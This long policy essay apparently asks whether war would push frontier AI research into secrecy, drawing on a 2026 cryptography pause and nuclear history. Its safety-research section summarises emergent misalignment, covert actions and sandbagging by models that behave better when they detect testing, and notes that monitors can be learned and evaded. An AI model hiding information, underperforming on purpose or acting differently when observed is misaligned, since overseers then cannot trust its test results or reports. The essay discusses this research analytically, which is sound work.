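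The most likely reason for the difference is the damage each discovery could do. To use the lattice result, an attacker would need a quantum computer far beyond any that exists, whereas the unpublished weaknesses affect codes that people rely on now. The lattice result was published on November 30, well after Anthropic's reported halt in October, so the pause apparently applied to new research and still allowed the company to publish some of what it already had.

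Outsiders could judge the lattice papers for themselves, but they have had to guess at the unpublished findings. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects the guesses. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the algorithms the NSA's guidance flagged that ordinary computers could be used to attack 256-bit elliptic curves, a common kind of code. The security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a source he trusted that one such curve was broken in the technical sense, which can fall well short of a usable attack. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, which had received a briefing, advised people to assume that RSA was affected too. The Financial Times' sources said that the findings did not compromise the common 2,048-bit version of RSA.

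Georgy Flerov drew his conclusions about the American bomb in much the same way, from missing journal articles. But here the people left guessing include those who must repair the systems. Soghoian understands that the cryptographers who know the details are sworn to secrecy, and he fears a rushed, expensive replacement of software across the economy.

Knodel is more accepting of secrecy. She thinks responsible disclosure sometimes means waiting, and she points out that even the review panel's new website set off rumors before the lattice papers appeared.

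### The case for the pause and the case against

Altman argues that cryptography is a special case because the government has such a strong interest in it. *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a longer extract, in which Altman also says that anyone designing a stronger code has to look for attacks on it, and that many of those attacks would probably work on older codes as well. Defensive research therefore produces attacks on systems still in use, and somebody has to control who sees them.

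A halt also protects against theft, since nobody can steal a method that no one has found. Mowshowitz accepts this and wants the government to make the rules, but he expects the halt to gain only a few months to perhaps two years. The companies are still training better models, and each one makes code-breaking easier. If work resumes after a long pause, many weaknesses could emerge at once, with little time to fix them.

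Soghoian objects that the United States cannot keep a monopoly over mathematics, because foreign companies will do the research that Americans are not allowed to do. The history of cryptography partly supports him. Academics independently found public-key methods and differential cryptanalysis, but the NSA and IBM kept their lead on differential cryptanalysis for some 16 years. The lead is probably much shorter now. One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind and said that Anthropic had already lost nearly two months to the pause. Mowshowitz puts the gap in this field closer to a year. On either estimate, a pause is useful mainly if people replace the vulnerable codes in the meantime, and the December 2 warning was an attempt to get them to do so.

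Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, supported holding back details of a discovery while defenders respond, but not slowing the research itself (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field. OpenAI and Anthropic cited her argument in their joint statement, which suggests that they had doubts about the pause even as they cooperated with the government.

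The NSA also has conflicting interests as a referee because it both protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones. Soghoian told Reuters that outsiders can never be sure which role drives its decisions. Only people with access to classified information know whether the agency had already found these weaknesses and was using them. The history of DES makes that a fair question, but it is also a reason not to assume the worst, since the NSA let IBM protect DES against the secret attack.

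Classification would burden foreign researchers most. According to one of Reuters' sources, some cryptographers who are not American could have their own work classified and then be forbidden to read it. The United States normally gives clearances only to its citizens, so a foreign employee who found a flaw might have to hand over the finding and leave the project. Davida, by contrast, kept access to the invention he could not discuss. AI companies, which employ many foreign experts, would have to seek exemptions or reserve the work for Americans.

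### How far the case carries over

The 2026 pause is good evidence that officials can halt civilian mathematical research in peacetime without a court order or a new statute. They needed the cooperation of only three companies. In this respect AI research is easier to control than cryptography was in the 1970s and 1980s, when the NSA faced professors scattered across many universities who could work with little equipment, and any of them could ignore the agency. Frontier AI research needs enormous computing power, so a few companies do most of it, and those companies also want the government's permission, contracts and goodwill.

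The reasons for secrecy in cryptography do not apply as easily to AI research. A cryptographic weakness is a specific fact that an attacker could use against existing systems, and defenders already have replacement codes. Most AI research, such as a paper on training models efficiently, neither reveals such a weakness nor has a ready defense. The NSA also has decades of experience judging code-breaking results, and no agency has a comparable record with general AI research.

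Controls may still be hard to confine to cryptography, because a model that gets better at mathematics in general also gets better at breaking codes. Some people who worry about AI would welcome wider controls. Mowshowitz quotes Evan Miyazono, who says he will believe Washington understands the danger when it requires clearances for any capabilities research. Such rules could exempt safety papers, but that would depend on how officials separated safety research from capabilities research, and much of the work on breaking codes with AI already counts as safety testing.

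The Clipper chip is probably a better guide for safety research than DES. The designers of DES knew which attack they had to resist, so they could build in the defense despite the secrecy. Safety researchers often do not know in advance how a model will fail, and like Blaze, they may find the problem in a part of the system that no reviewer was asked to check. Officials could also face the NSA's old conflict of interest. If a researcher discovered a way to make many companies' AI agents disobey their owners, developers everywhere would need the details to fix the flaw, but an intelligence agency might prefer to use the method against a rival.

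## Would a war put frontier AI research behind secrecy?

The code-breaking pause of 2026 covered one subject at three companies, while the Manhattan Project took over a whole field of physics and its experts, and even its existence was secret. A war could bring either level of secrecy to AI research, or something in between, so testing the first premise on AI means asking how much secrecy a war would bring as well as whether it would bring any.

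### Four degrees of secrecy

The mildest degree of secrecy is a *requested pause*, in which officials ask companies to stop work on a single topic or keep its results private. The companies remain free to publish everything else.

Under *classified testing*, officials examine models before release and keep the tests, the results or the rules secret. The United States has already moved partway toward this. The White House finished a voluntary framework for evaluating AI models by its August 1, 2026 deadline, but it would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using them (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Days later, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) described officials and companies working together on secret safety measures while lawmakers attacked the administration's "ad-hoc" approach.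 By mid-October, outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

A government could next require *secret methods and weights*. A company would have to keep its training methods and trained models from anyone outside an approved group, and unlike a firm guarding a trade secret, it could not later choose to publish them. The methods are harder to guard than the weights. Harris and Harris (2025) interviewed researchers at leading laboratories for *America's Superintelligence Project*, a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI. The researchers generally believed that a single insight could make training ten times more efficient and that one expert could explain it to another in ten minutes. Guarding such insights means controlling whom researchers talk to.

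The last degree of secrecy is a *closed project*, where staff need security clearances, work at guarded sites and publish nothing without permission. Outsiders could not check such a project, so *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes internal checks, including protected channels for dissent, risk thresholds beyond which development must stop, and a board with legal authority from Congress to approve or reject the training of new models.

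| Degree | What becomes secret | What outsiders can still see | Nearest example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested pause | Work on one topic | Research on every other topic | Code-breaking research, autumn 2026 |
| Classified testing | Government tests, results or rules | The company's own tests and papers | White House framework, August 2026 |
| Secret methods and weights | How companies train models, and the models themselves | Products on sale, and findings that reveal no method | None yet in full |
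| Closed project | Nearly all research, perhaps even its existence | Whatever officials release | Manhattan Project |

Different degrees can apply at once. A government could close off work on the newest model while customers went on using last year's.

### Forecasts of a closed project

The best-known prediction of a closed project came from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. OpenAI fired him, allegedly for leaking sensitive information, after he wrote an internal memo criticizing its security. His June 2024 manifesto, *Situational Awareness*, predicted in the chapter *IV. The Project* that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be running some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at nearly all intellectual work.

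Aschenbrenner expected a core team of a few hundred researchers to move to a secure location. He also expected the laboratories to merge more or less "voluntarily" (his quotation marks) and Congress to spend trillions of dollars on chips and power. He did not think this required literal nationalization, and suggested that the companies might work for the Defense Department much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do.

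His main reason for secrecy was the risk of theft. In another chapter, *Lock Down the Labs*, he complained that AI companies compared their security with that of "random tech startups" rather than with that of major defense projects. He thought that no private company could hold off a determined foreign intelligence service alone, and that researchers would therefore have to work inside a SCIF, a sealed room for handling classified information, and accept extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave.

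War plays a small part in this forecast. Aschenbrenner expected the government to act after a frightening demonstration, such as an AI system that hacked critical infrastructure, or after officials discovered how deeply Chinese spies had infiltrated the laboratories. He thought this would happen "even if we're lucky enough to not be in a major war". He compared it to the Covid-19 pandemic, when American officials did little for weeks and then shut down the country and spent more than 10% of national income.

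*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes rising secrecy in more detail. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, shows the government a model that hacks almost as well as the best human hackers. China steals the model's weights, and the White House adds military and intelligence staff to the company's security team. Three months later, a clause in OpenBrain's defense contract requires everyone working on its models to have a security clearance within two months. Most employees get one, but the company sidelines or fires some foreigners, some people with suspect political views, and some AI safety sympathizers, who it fears might become whistleblowers. Britain's AI safety institute learns nothing about the new models, because OpenBrain had promised to share only models it was about to release to the public. By late summer the government is wiretapping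 employees.

In the fictional AI 2027 scenario, all this happens before any war, although both countries move forces around Taiwan. The secrecy comes through a contract the company has already signed, which is also the easiest route under existing law. Its authors later pushed back the central forecast behind the scenario by about a year and a half, but some of the scenario has held up. One of them wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that people would fear AI for hacking before they feared it for biological weapons, and hacking prompted the government's intervention in June 2026. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), on the same blog, he credited the scenario with predicting "something like the fight over Fable". That credit is fair, although he was judging his own team's work.

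Harris and Harris spent a year on their study and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including former special forces operators and intelligence officers. They published it with passages blacked out. They wanted data centers far from cities, background checks covering relatives' locations and travel histories, and reviews of staff members' personal phones and laptops. They also thought guards and locks alone could not defend any laboratory, so the project would need its own operations against foreign spies and foreign AI projects.

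Harris and Harris mentioned war mostly as a result of the AI race. They feared that progress toward AI far more capable than people might cause a crisis, "maybe even a hot war", because rivals would sabotage or attack a laboratory that was about to succeed. If they are right, a government might impose secrecy on AI research before any fighting began, either to prevent a war or to prepare for one.

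The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) made a Manhattan-style program for AGI its top recommendation. The *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump's Transition Team* from SCSP, a Washington think tank, also proposed "moonshot" programs modeled on the Manhattan Project. But both mainly wanted speed. *Bipartisan Report Recommends Manhattan Project Approach to Develop Advanced AI Systems* (Rinko, 2024) describes the Commission's plan as multiyear contracts, the highest priority rating for defense supplies, and a partnership with private companies. Such a program could run for years without making any papers secret. *An influential congressional commission is calling for a militarized race* called the Commission's evidence that China was racing toward AGI "threadbare".

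On June 30, 2026, the day the Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic's models, CIA director Ratcliffe described the abilities of frontier models as "akin to digital nuclear weapons" (Ratcliffe, 2026, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit*). This was the strongest language from a serving official. An official who believes this has an obvious reason to treat AI research as the United States treats weapons design. But Ratcliffe spent most of the speech promising that the CIA would buy more technology from private companies, and do so faster.

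### Why officials might leave the laboratories open

Ratcliffe's promise reflects how the American government now gets its AI. The CIA used to need up to 24 months to acquire a new technology and at least nine more to check its security, by which time the technology was out of date. He wants to complete most purchases within six months, and the agency had made nearly 400 in the previous six months. Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks, where officials use them for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. Because these models are versions of a product that anyone can buy, officials can keep their use secret without hiding the research behind them, and they benefit from every improvement that commercial customers pay for. The Army could close off atomic bomb research in 1942 without losing a supplier because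 the bomb had no commercial market.

A closed project would also need a lot of money. Harris and Harris noted that the largest computing companies expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, mostly for AI, almost a fifth of the federal government's discretionary budget. Private investors had paid for most of what such a project would need and expected a return. In the scenario *AI 2027*, advisers warn the President that nationalizing OpenBrain would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs", and he decides to wait. OpenBrain later sells a cheaper version of its best model to the public and keeps the best one to itself.

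Aschenbrenner answered the objection about money with the example of Boeing, which built bombers for the military and then used the same technology for the 707 airliner. He expected AI companies to do the same once the dangerous period had passed. Harris and Harris suggested paying investors out of sales of any model that the project judged safe to release. Both answers are plausible, but in both the government would guard the newest methods and weights while letting sales continue, and would have little reason to hide the whole industry.

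Many of the best researchers are also foreigners, who rarely qualify for clearances. Harris and Harris, citing one senior researcher, put the foreign-born share at well over half. They suggested expanding a program that gives foreign staff at the national laboratories limited access to classified work. In *AI 2027*, the company can do without the people it loses because AI systems already do most of the research. The shortage of cleared staff matters less as AI takes over more of the work, so it may help keep research open for only a few more years.

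The last objection is that secrecy would come too late. Harris and Harris advised officials to assume that the Chinese government already knows every secret method the American laboratories have. Chinese engineers also develop their own methods. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, combined three fairly simple techniques that made its training more than ten times as efficient, then published them. Chinese companies have also kept releasing strong open-weight models not far behind the American ones.

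Harris and Harris replied that past leaks are a bad reason to leak whatever comes next. Judging by history, officials are likely to act on that view, whether or not it is wise. The American government made fission research secret even though physicists in several countries had already published the basics. Officials who think a few months' lead could decide a war will probably try to protect it.

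Most of the energy, defense and security specialists Harris and Harris consulted, including some who worked in government, doubted that the government could run such a project day to day, because AI research moves too quickly. They thought officials should supervise security, control of the AI systems and the chain of command, and leave the research to the companies. That would put methods and weights under government protection without turning the laboratories into a new Los Alamos.

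### The war with Iran

In 2026 the United States fought a war while its companies were building the world's most capable AI models. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28 (Jeyaretnam and de Guzman, *The U.S. and Israeli War With Iran, Explained*, 2026). American forces did much of the fighting. On the same day, the President ordered the American part of the attack, Operation Epic Fury, according to the White House's *Peace Through Strength* (2026).

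President Trump announced a two-week ceasefire on April 7, but the conflict continued. In early May the United States was still trying to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, a vital route for oil tankers, according to ABC News' *4 phases of the Iran war* (2026). In mid-June the United States and Iran were preparing to sign a deal in Geneva that left the nuclear questions for later, according to the Washington Examiner's *CIA's Ratcliffe warns Trump about Iran's willingness to abandon nuke* (2026). Task & Purpose's *Tracking America's latest conflict* reports that at least 21 American service members have been killed and that the fighting never "truly ceased".

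If this war had driven AI research into secrecy, new controls should have appeared soon after February 28, officials should have connected them with the fighting, and the secret subjects should have been ones that mattered against Iran. None of this happened. In March, with the war under way, the intelligence agencies publicly discussed the use of AI in combat in their annual report on threats, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). The limits on AI that did appear that year had other causes:

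- In the spring Anthropic held back its Mythos model because of its hacking ability and gave selected defenders early access. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, describes this as the company's own decision.
- The June 12 directive against Mythos and Fable came 15 weeks into the war, as the two sides were closing in on a deal, and arose from concern about hacking.
- By mid-July the administration was deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*.
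- The code-breaking pause came in the autumn, months after the war's heaviest strikes, and followed discoveries about cryptography.

The war may still have had some influence, since officials worried about Iranian cyberattacks would have had more reason to fear a model that finds software flaws. But the government did not cite the war as a reason for any of these steps, and the models' new abilities are enough to explain each of them.

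The Iran war was also a limited test of whether war makes AI research secret. Iran builds no frontier models and has few of the chips needed to run one, so American officials had little reason to fear that it would copy a training method. American physicists in 1940, by contrast, had good reason to fear that Germany could use their papers. The Iran war is therefore evidence that war does not always make AI research secret, but it is much weaker evidence about what would happen in a war with China.

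### How hard officials will press a company

Two days before the attack on Iran, Anthropic made public a dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use its models. The company's contracts had never allowed mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, but officials now insisted on "any lawful use". Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the Pentagon had threatened to remove the company from its systems, label it a supply-chain risk, and use the Defense Production Act to force it to drop its safeguards. He pointed out that the last two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated its model as essential.

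Amodei refused, and the government carried out its threat to label the company. According to HSF Kramer, a California court ruled that one version of the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but a federal appeals court upheld another in September 2026. In a contract dispute before the war started, officials used a penalty that had never been applied to an American company. They would probably go at least that far in wartime.

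The Pentagon wanted fewer limits on how it used Anthropic's product and did not ask the company to hide any research. That year Anthropic fought the demand to remove safeguards, despite considerable losses, but complied at once with the June directive and reportedly with the NSA's request to pause code-breaking work. These responses suggest a laboratory may need very little pressure to keep research secret if it sees secrecy as the responsible choice, especially when officials describe a real danger. It could therefore agree to secrecy even if it refuses demands about weapons.

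### What China does

China already restricts some AI researchers without being at war. Harris and Harris collected press reports from early 2025 about DeepSeek, which had reportedly taken some employees' passports to stop them from traveling abroad because they knew things that might be trade secrets "or even state secrets". According to the reports, local governments called recruiters who tried to hire its staff and told them to stop, and investors had to go through the Communist Party committee of Zhejiang Province, where DeepSeek is based, before approaching the company. These reports are second-hand and concern a single company, so they cannot show how common such rules are.

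DeepSeek published its models and many of its methods during the same period. If its case is typical, Chinese officials worry more about losing researchers than about revealing their methods. The leading American companies do almost the reverse, publishing few of their training methods but letting their staff travel, change jobs and talk. China's approach also protects knowledge that never appears in papers, such as which experiments failed.

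DeepSeek could quickly stop publishing its research, because Chinese officials already have influence over its staff and investors. American officials might then feel freer to impose secrecy, since the United States would be getting less foreign research in return for its own. Kokotajlo now favors openness instead. On a Lawfare podcast, he discussed a plan for the United States and China to be extremely open with each other about AI research, so that neither races ahead out of fear of what the other is hiding. A war between them would make that plan nearly impossible.

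### Which war would bring which degree

A war against a country without advanced AI would probably leave AI research about as open as before, as the Iran war did. Requested pauses and classified testing would continue, because models that can hack or break codes worry officials in peacetime too. The military would classify how it used AI in the fighting, but a university or company could still publish a paper on training or safety.

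A crisis with China, such as a blockade of Taiwan, could lead to secrecy around AI methods and model weights before any fighting began. American physicists accepted control of their papers before the United States entered the Second World War. Officials could begin with an "is informed" letter restricting foreign staff, then write secrecy terms into defense contracts and ask AI companies to stop publishing training methods. After the events of 2026, the companies would probably agree to much of this, at least for their newest models.

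Officials would have the strongest reasons for a closed project in a direct war with China, but a short war might end before they could build one. Harris and Harris found the ordinary process for Top Secret clearances too slow. Teams studying whether an existing data center could be secured against a foreign state had tentatively concluded that it could not, so the project would need new buildings. Congress would have to fund the project and pass a new law if any company refused to join. For the first months, companies would probably keep working at their own sites, with their methods and model weights under guard and many of their foreign staff shut out.

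A long war with China would give the government time to go further. If the fighting cut off the supply of AI chips from Taiwan, officials would have to ration what was left. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the White House plans to use the Defense Production Act to give rival companies' data centers to OpenBrain, which would raise its share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%. Concentrating scarce chips in one or two guarded laboratories would make a closed project much easier to run, and researchers who wanted to keep working on the strongest models would have to work there.

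## What safety research loses when it cannot be published

If a long war moved the strongest AI models into one or two guarded laboratories, safety researchers would have to work there too. The third premise is that safety work would suffer without openness.

Suppose a company finds that its model behaves better when it detects that someone is testing it. If the company publishes the finding, other developers can run the same experiment on their own models, and a graduate student may spot a mistake in how the company counted bad behavior. Hospitals that use the model can learn not to rely on its test scores, and another researcher may design a test that the model cannot recognize. Secrecy would prevent or delay all of this, although a few readers with access to the finding could do some of it. Two episodes in nuclear history show what can go wrong without such readers.

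### Oak Ridge

In 1944, staff at the Manhattan Project's plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were learning to separate uranium-235, which splits easily, from the much more common uranium-238. Under the project's compartmentalization policy, most workers did not know what they were making. Senior staff knew they were separating uranium, but not how a bomb worked.

Feynman's memoir *Los Alamos From Below* describes a result of this secrecy. Los Alamos kept sending Oak Ridge instructions for measuring the uranium-235 in a sample, and Oak Ridge kept getting the measurement wrong. Emilio Segrè, a physicist at Los Alamos, insisted on visiting the plant. The Army objected that its policy was to keep Los Alamos information in one place, but eventually let him go. There, Segrè saw workers wheeling a large container of uranium dissolved in water. He asked, "Won't it explode?" when they told him they would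 handle the purified uranium the same way.

The Army knew roughly how much purified uranium a bomb needed (Feynman remembered about 20 kilograms) and reasoned that the plant was safe because it would never hold that much. But water slows neutrons, and slow neutrons split uranium-235 far more effectively. Feynman estimated that a solution needed perhaps a hundredth as much uranium to start a chain reaction. The radiation could have killed people nearby, although the solution would not have exploded like a bomb. The physicists at Los Alamos considered the effect of water on neutrons elementary, but nobody at Oak Ridge had heard of it.

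Oppenheimer had Segrè survey the whole Oak Ridge plant while two groups at Los Alamos calculated how much uranium could safely be kept together. One group worked on uranium in solution and the other, Feynman's, on dry powder. When Feynman went to the plant to present the results, he found the situation worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed boxes of uranium stacked in one room, but not the boxes on the other side of the same wall.

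A colonel wanted Feynman to tell the staff what to do without explaining how neutrons behave. Feynman answered that people could not obey rules unless they understood the reasons for them. He added, using a line from Oppenheimer, that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff were fully informed. The colonel agreed after thinking for five minutes. The staff learned to put cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, into the solutions and to space the boxes apart. They also set up groups to make their own calculations.

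Engineers then redesigned the new plant so that no single stuck valve could let uranium build up. A few months later they showed Feynman the blueprints, which he could not read. Unsure whether one symbol meant a valve or a window, he pointed to one and asked what would happen if that valve got stuck. The engineers traced the pipes and saw that he had found a flaw.

The physics in these stories is sound, but Feynman told them about thirty years later and enjoyed telling them. The National Park Service's *Manhattan Project Scientists* confirms that he worked briefly on nuclear safety at Oak Ridge, but it doesn't confirm the details of the stories.

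Making the plant safe only required passing knowledge from one secret site to another, without publishing it, so the episode is stronger evidence against strict compartmentalization than against classification. Still, the discovery was partly luck, because Segrè had gone to Oak Ridge about a different problem. The staff could not have asked Los Alamos for the missing fact because they did not know anything was missing.

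### Chernobyl and the warnings before it

The Soviet engineers who ran RBMK reactors, the type used at Chernobyl, also had rules without the reasons behind them. An RBMK uses graphite to slow neutrons and water to carry away heat. The water also absorbs some neutrons, so when it boils into steam, the chain reaction can speed up and produce still more steam. The strength of this effect depends on the fuel and on how many control rods are in the core.

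Operators lower control rods into a reactor to absorb neutrons and slow the reaction. In the RBMK, a length of graphite hung below the absorbing part of most rods. When a rod was all the way up, about 1.25 meters of water lay beneath the graphite. Lowering the rod pushed this water out and replaced it with graphite, which absorbs fewer neutrons. For the first few seconds, an emergency shutdown could therefore speed up the reaction at the bottom of the core. The rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

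*The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), by safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes two main warnings. The first was a 1975 accident at Leningrad Unit 1, which indicated that a local surge in the reaction could damage the reactor. Afterward, according to Nuclear Engineering International, the authorities tightened the rules on the reactivity margin. This is the absorption still available in the core, measured in equivalent control rods. Below 26 rods, operators needed the chief engineer's permission to continue, and below 15 they had to shut the reactor down. Staff at Chernobyl and other plants thought the limits were meant to help them spread power evenly through the core.

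The limits mattered more urgently because, with few control rods in the core, steam accelerated the reaction much more strongly and an emergency shutdown was more likely to speed it up further. The operators did not know this. The organizations that ran the plants also communicated so poorly that Chernobyl's staff did not know what had caused the Leningrad accident.

The second warning did reach the plants. In late 1983, engineers starting up the first reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania found by experiment that lowering the rods could speed up the reaction. Tests on Chernobyl's Unit 4 showed the same. The reactor's scientific manager warned that this was dangerous, and the chief design engineer told the other plants that he would change the design and limit how many rods operators could fully withdraw, but he did neither. Many people apparently believed that the dangerous conditions would never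 occur.

They occurred on April 26, 1986, during a test at Unit 4. The operators had raised almost all the rods. The computer that calculated the margin was about 50 meters from the control desk, took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a figure and had become unreliable, so the operators probably did not know how low the margin was. Soviet investigators later calculated that a shutdown would have strongly slowed the reaction if the margin had been about 30 rods, but that with a margin of seven it would have sped the reaction up for the first eight seconds. The advisers concluded that the shutdown was probably a decisive factor in destroying the reactor, though nobody knows for certain what started the surge.

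Outsiders helped expose the flaw. At a meeting in Vienna that August, Soviet experts blamed the accident on the operators and did not mention the fault in the rods. The advisers at first accepted their account. Analysts elsewhere then tried to reproduce the power surge from the Soviet figures. Some found that steam alone could not easily explain it and suggested the rods as another cause. Soviet experts acknowledged the effect in 1987, about four years after their colleagues had discovered it. Engineers later fitted better rods, cut the insertion time to 12 seconds and added a separate fast shutdown system.

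The IAEA advisers thought that independent review would "surely" have revealed the design faults earlier. But they also blamed weak regulators, pressure to produce electricity, and operators who changed the test on the spot, so openness alone might not have prevented the accident. The lessons of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania were public, and the Soviet authorities did not act on them.

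The people at Ignalina who understood the danger could not make anyone fix it. Publication would have exposed the designers to pressure from people who did not depend on them, and the staff of every RBMK would have learned why the limits mattered. Modern AI resembles the reactors because thousands of products may run on copies of a single model, and a flaw in that model may affect all of them.

### What outside researchers have found

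Anyone who can use an AI model can experiment on it, so outsiders can contribute more to AI safety than they could to reactor design. For example, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues first reported "emergent misalignment" in early 2025 and published a fuller version in *Nature* in January 2026, as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*.

Researchers used a service OpenAI offers its customers to give GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security holes and did not tell the user. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of questions, it gave harmful or malicious answers about 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never did. In a newer model the rate reached about 50%.

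The researchers also trained a model on the same insecure code, but changed the requests so that users asked for the code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. This model did not become malicious, so the code itself was not the cause. The malicious model seemed to have learned something about the intentions behind the code.

Other researchers quickly built on the result. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced the same effect in models with only half a billion parameters, small enough to study with little compute. Researchers at OpenAI found a pattern of internal activity in affected models that could predict the behavior, and they linked it to a "toxic persona". They also found that a few hundred examples of good behavior largely reversed the effect.

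The researchers found the effect by accident while studying whether models can describe their own learned behavior. A cleared team could have run the original experiment, which was neither large nor expensive, but no official would have known to assign one. Several of the researchers worked outside the United States, including one at the Warsaw University of Technology, and would have had trouble getting an American clearance. Companies that give models extra training also needed the warning, and a classified report would have reached few of them.

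Joint research can be easier to do in secret. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a London organization that tests models for deception, published the results of an attempt to stop models from acting covertly, for example by hiding information from users or deliberately doing badly on a test. They trained two OpenAI models, o3 and the smaller o4-mini, to recall and reason about rules against such behavior before acting. Across 26 tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

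The trained models also recognized more often that they were being tested, and the researchers showed that this explained part of the fall in covert actions. The fall therefore overstated how much the models had changed, and a customer who saw only the headline figures would have trusted the models too much.

This work already depended on confidential access, because Apollo's researchers needed to read reasoning that OpenAI does not show its customers. A government willing to clear a mostly British team could have classified the project and kept the same researchers. Classification would have harmed the research itself less than its later use by other developers, who could run the tests and check whether their own models behaved well only when observed.

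The dispute over Fable in June 2026 shows the value of a reader who took no part in the research. Katie Moussouris, an outside security expert, could dispute how serious the problem was only because she had read Amazon's paper. If officials had classified the paper, she could not have read it without a clearance and a need to know.

These cases are not a fair sample of all safety research, because outsiders cannot see the findings that companies keep to themselves. Company researchers might have found emergent misalignment first and fixed it quietly, but other developers would still have gone on making the same mistake.

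### The case against building AGI in secret

Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, made a broad case for openness in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025.

He expected developers to keep AGI secret for months. He guessed that companies usually announced a new capability about three to nine months after reaching it. With AGI, a company's leaders would want to wait longer because they feared a public backlash, faster competition or a government shutdown. They would still tell the White House, partly for protection. If an employee later went public with a warning, a president who already knew about the project would be more likely to see the employee as a traitor than as a whistleblower.

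A few dozen people would then judge whether the system was safe, and an equally small group of executives and officials would choose which of their warnings to act on. The White House would hesitate to consult outside experts for fear of leaks. Kokotajlo thought the most likely outcome was that the system would have the wrong goals and the people in charge would believe it was safe.

His reasoning depends on distinguishing flaws that a system lets people find and correct from flaws that lead it to hide them or resist correction. Once a system is more capable than its developers and has wide access to their computers, a single flaw of the second type could be catastrophic. He expected several such flaws during a hurried project, especially one in which AI did much of the work.

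Kokotajlo also feared that secrecy would concentrate power. Even if the system worked as intended, the small group controlling it could use it against rivals or to take over the government. People with good intentions might be tempted too, for example if they feared being tried for reckless decisions they had made.

He once believed that openness would speed up a dangerous race, but he came to think that rivals would race as hard as they could anyway, and that China would probably learn about the project even if the American public did not. He pointed out that officials hid the Manhattan Project from Congress but failed to hide it from the Soviet Union.

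He still did not want companies to release the weights. He proposed that they instead do the following:

- publish their best internal results on tests of capability once models pass a set level;
- let at least 10,000 outside researchers use every model in internal use, under close monitoring;
- publish and update a safety case, meaning a reasoned argument that the system is not endangering the public;
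- let employees criticize the safety case in public without prior approval.

Kokotajlo estimated that this would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the safety problem. That figure is a guess, and extra people would help some kinds of research more than others. Many outsiders could search for ways to make a model misbehave, but fewer could improve a training method they were not allowed to see.

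Kokotajlo's example of a secret safety decision partly counts against his argument. Some Manhattan Project physicists worried that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, and others in that small, closed group did the calculations and correctly concluded that it would not. But they had well-established physics to work with. Kokotajlo argued that no comparable theory predicts what goals a model will acquire in training, and that researchers cannot reliably measure those goals afterward. One visit could supply the missing fact at Oak Ridge because people at Los Alamos already knew it. There is a better reason to have many people looking for the missing fact in AI safety, since it may be that nobody knows it yet.

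His claim that openness would do little harm is weaker. Chinese intelligence may know a great deal about American laboratories, but other American companies probably know less about each other. If one announced that it had reached a new capability, its competitors might take more risks. In wartime, officials would also have a strong reason to keep an enemy from learning what American systems could do, even if they suspected that its spies already had some of that information. They would almost certainly refuse to give 10,000 outsiders access.

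### When publishing a safety finding does harm

Some safety findings help attackers. A paper explaining how to get past a model's safeguards helps both the developer that needs to repair them and a criminal who wants instructions for a cyberattack. Publishing how a monitor works can also teach people to evade it. Models may learn to evade it too, because their training data includes internet text, such as papers about testing models.

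Other findings speed up capabilities research. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, some of them motivated by safety, showed that people could train an AI system by repeatedly choosing the better of two examples of its behavior. Developers later used this method to turn language models that only continued a text into assistants that followed instructions, including ChatGPT. The method helped make models better behaved, but it also made them much more useful, which attracted more investment. A government trying to stay ahead of a rival would have had good reason to keep it secret.

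These examples show that some safety research should be secret for a time, or at least that a reasonable official could think so, but they do not justify hiding all of it. Some governments that faced this problem in the past tried to keep their secrets few and well defined.

### The Corson report and NSDD-189

In the early 1980s American officials worried that the Soviet Union was strengthening its military with American research. The Defense Department and the National Science Foundation sponsored a study by a panel chaired by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. The people who briefed the panel included former NSA director Bobby Inman and the academic cryptographers Martin Hellman and Ronald Rivest. The panel published its findings in the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), usually called the Corson report.

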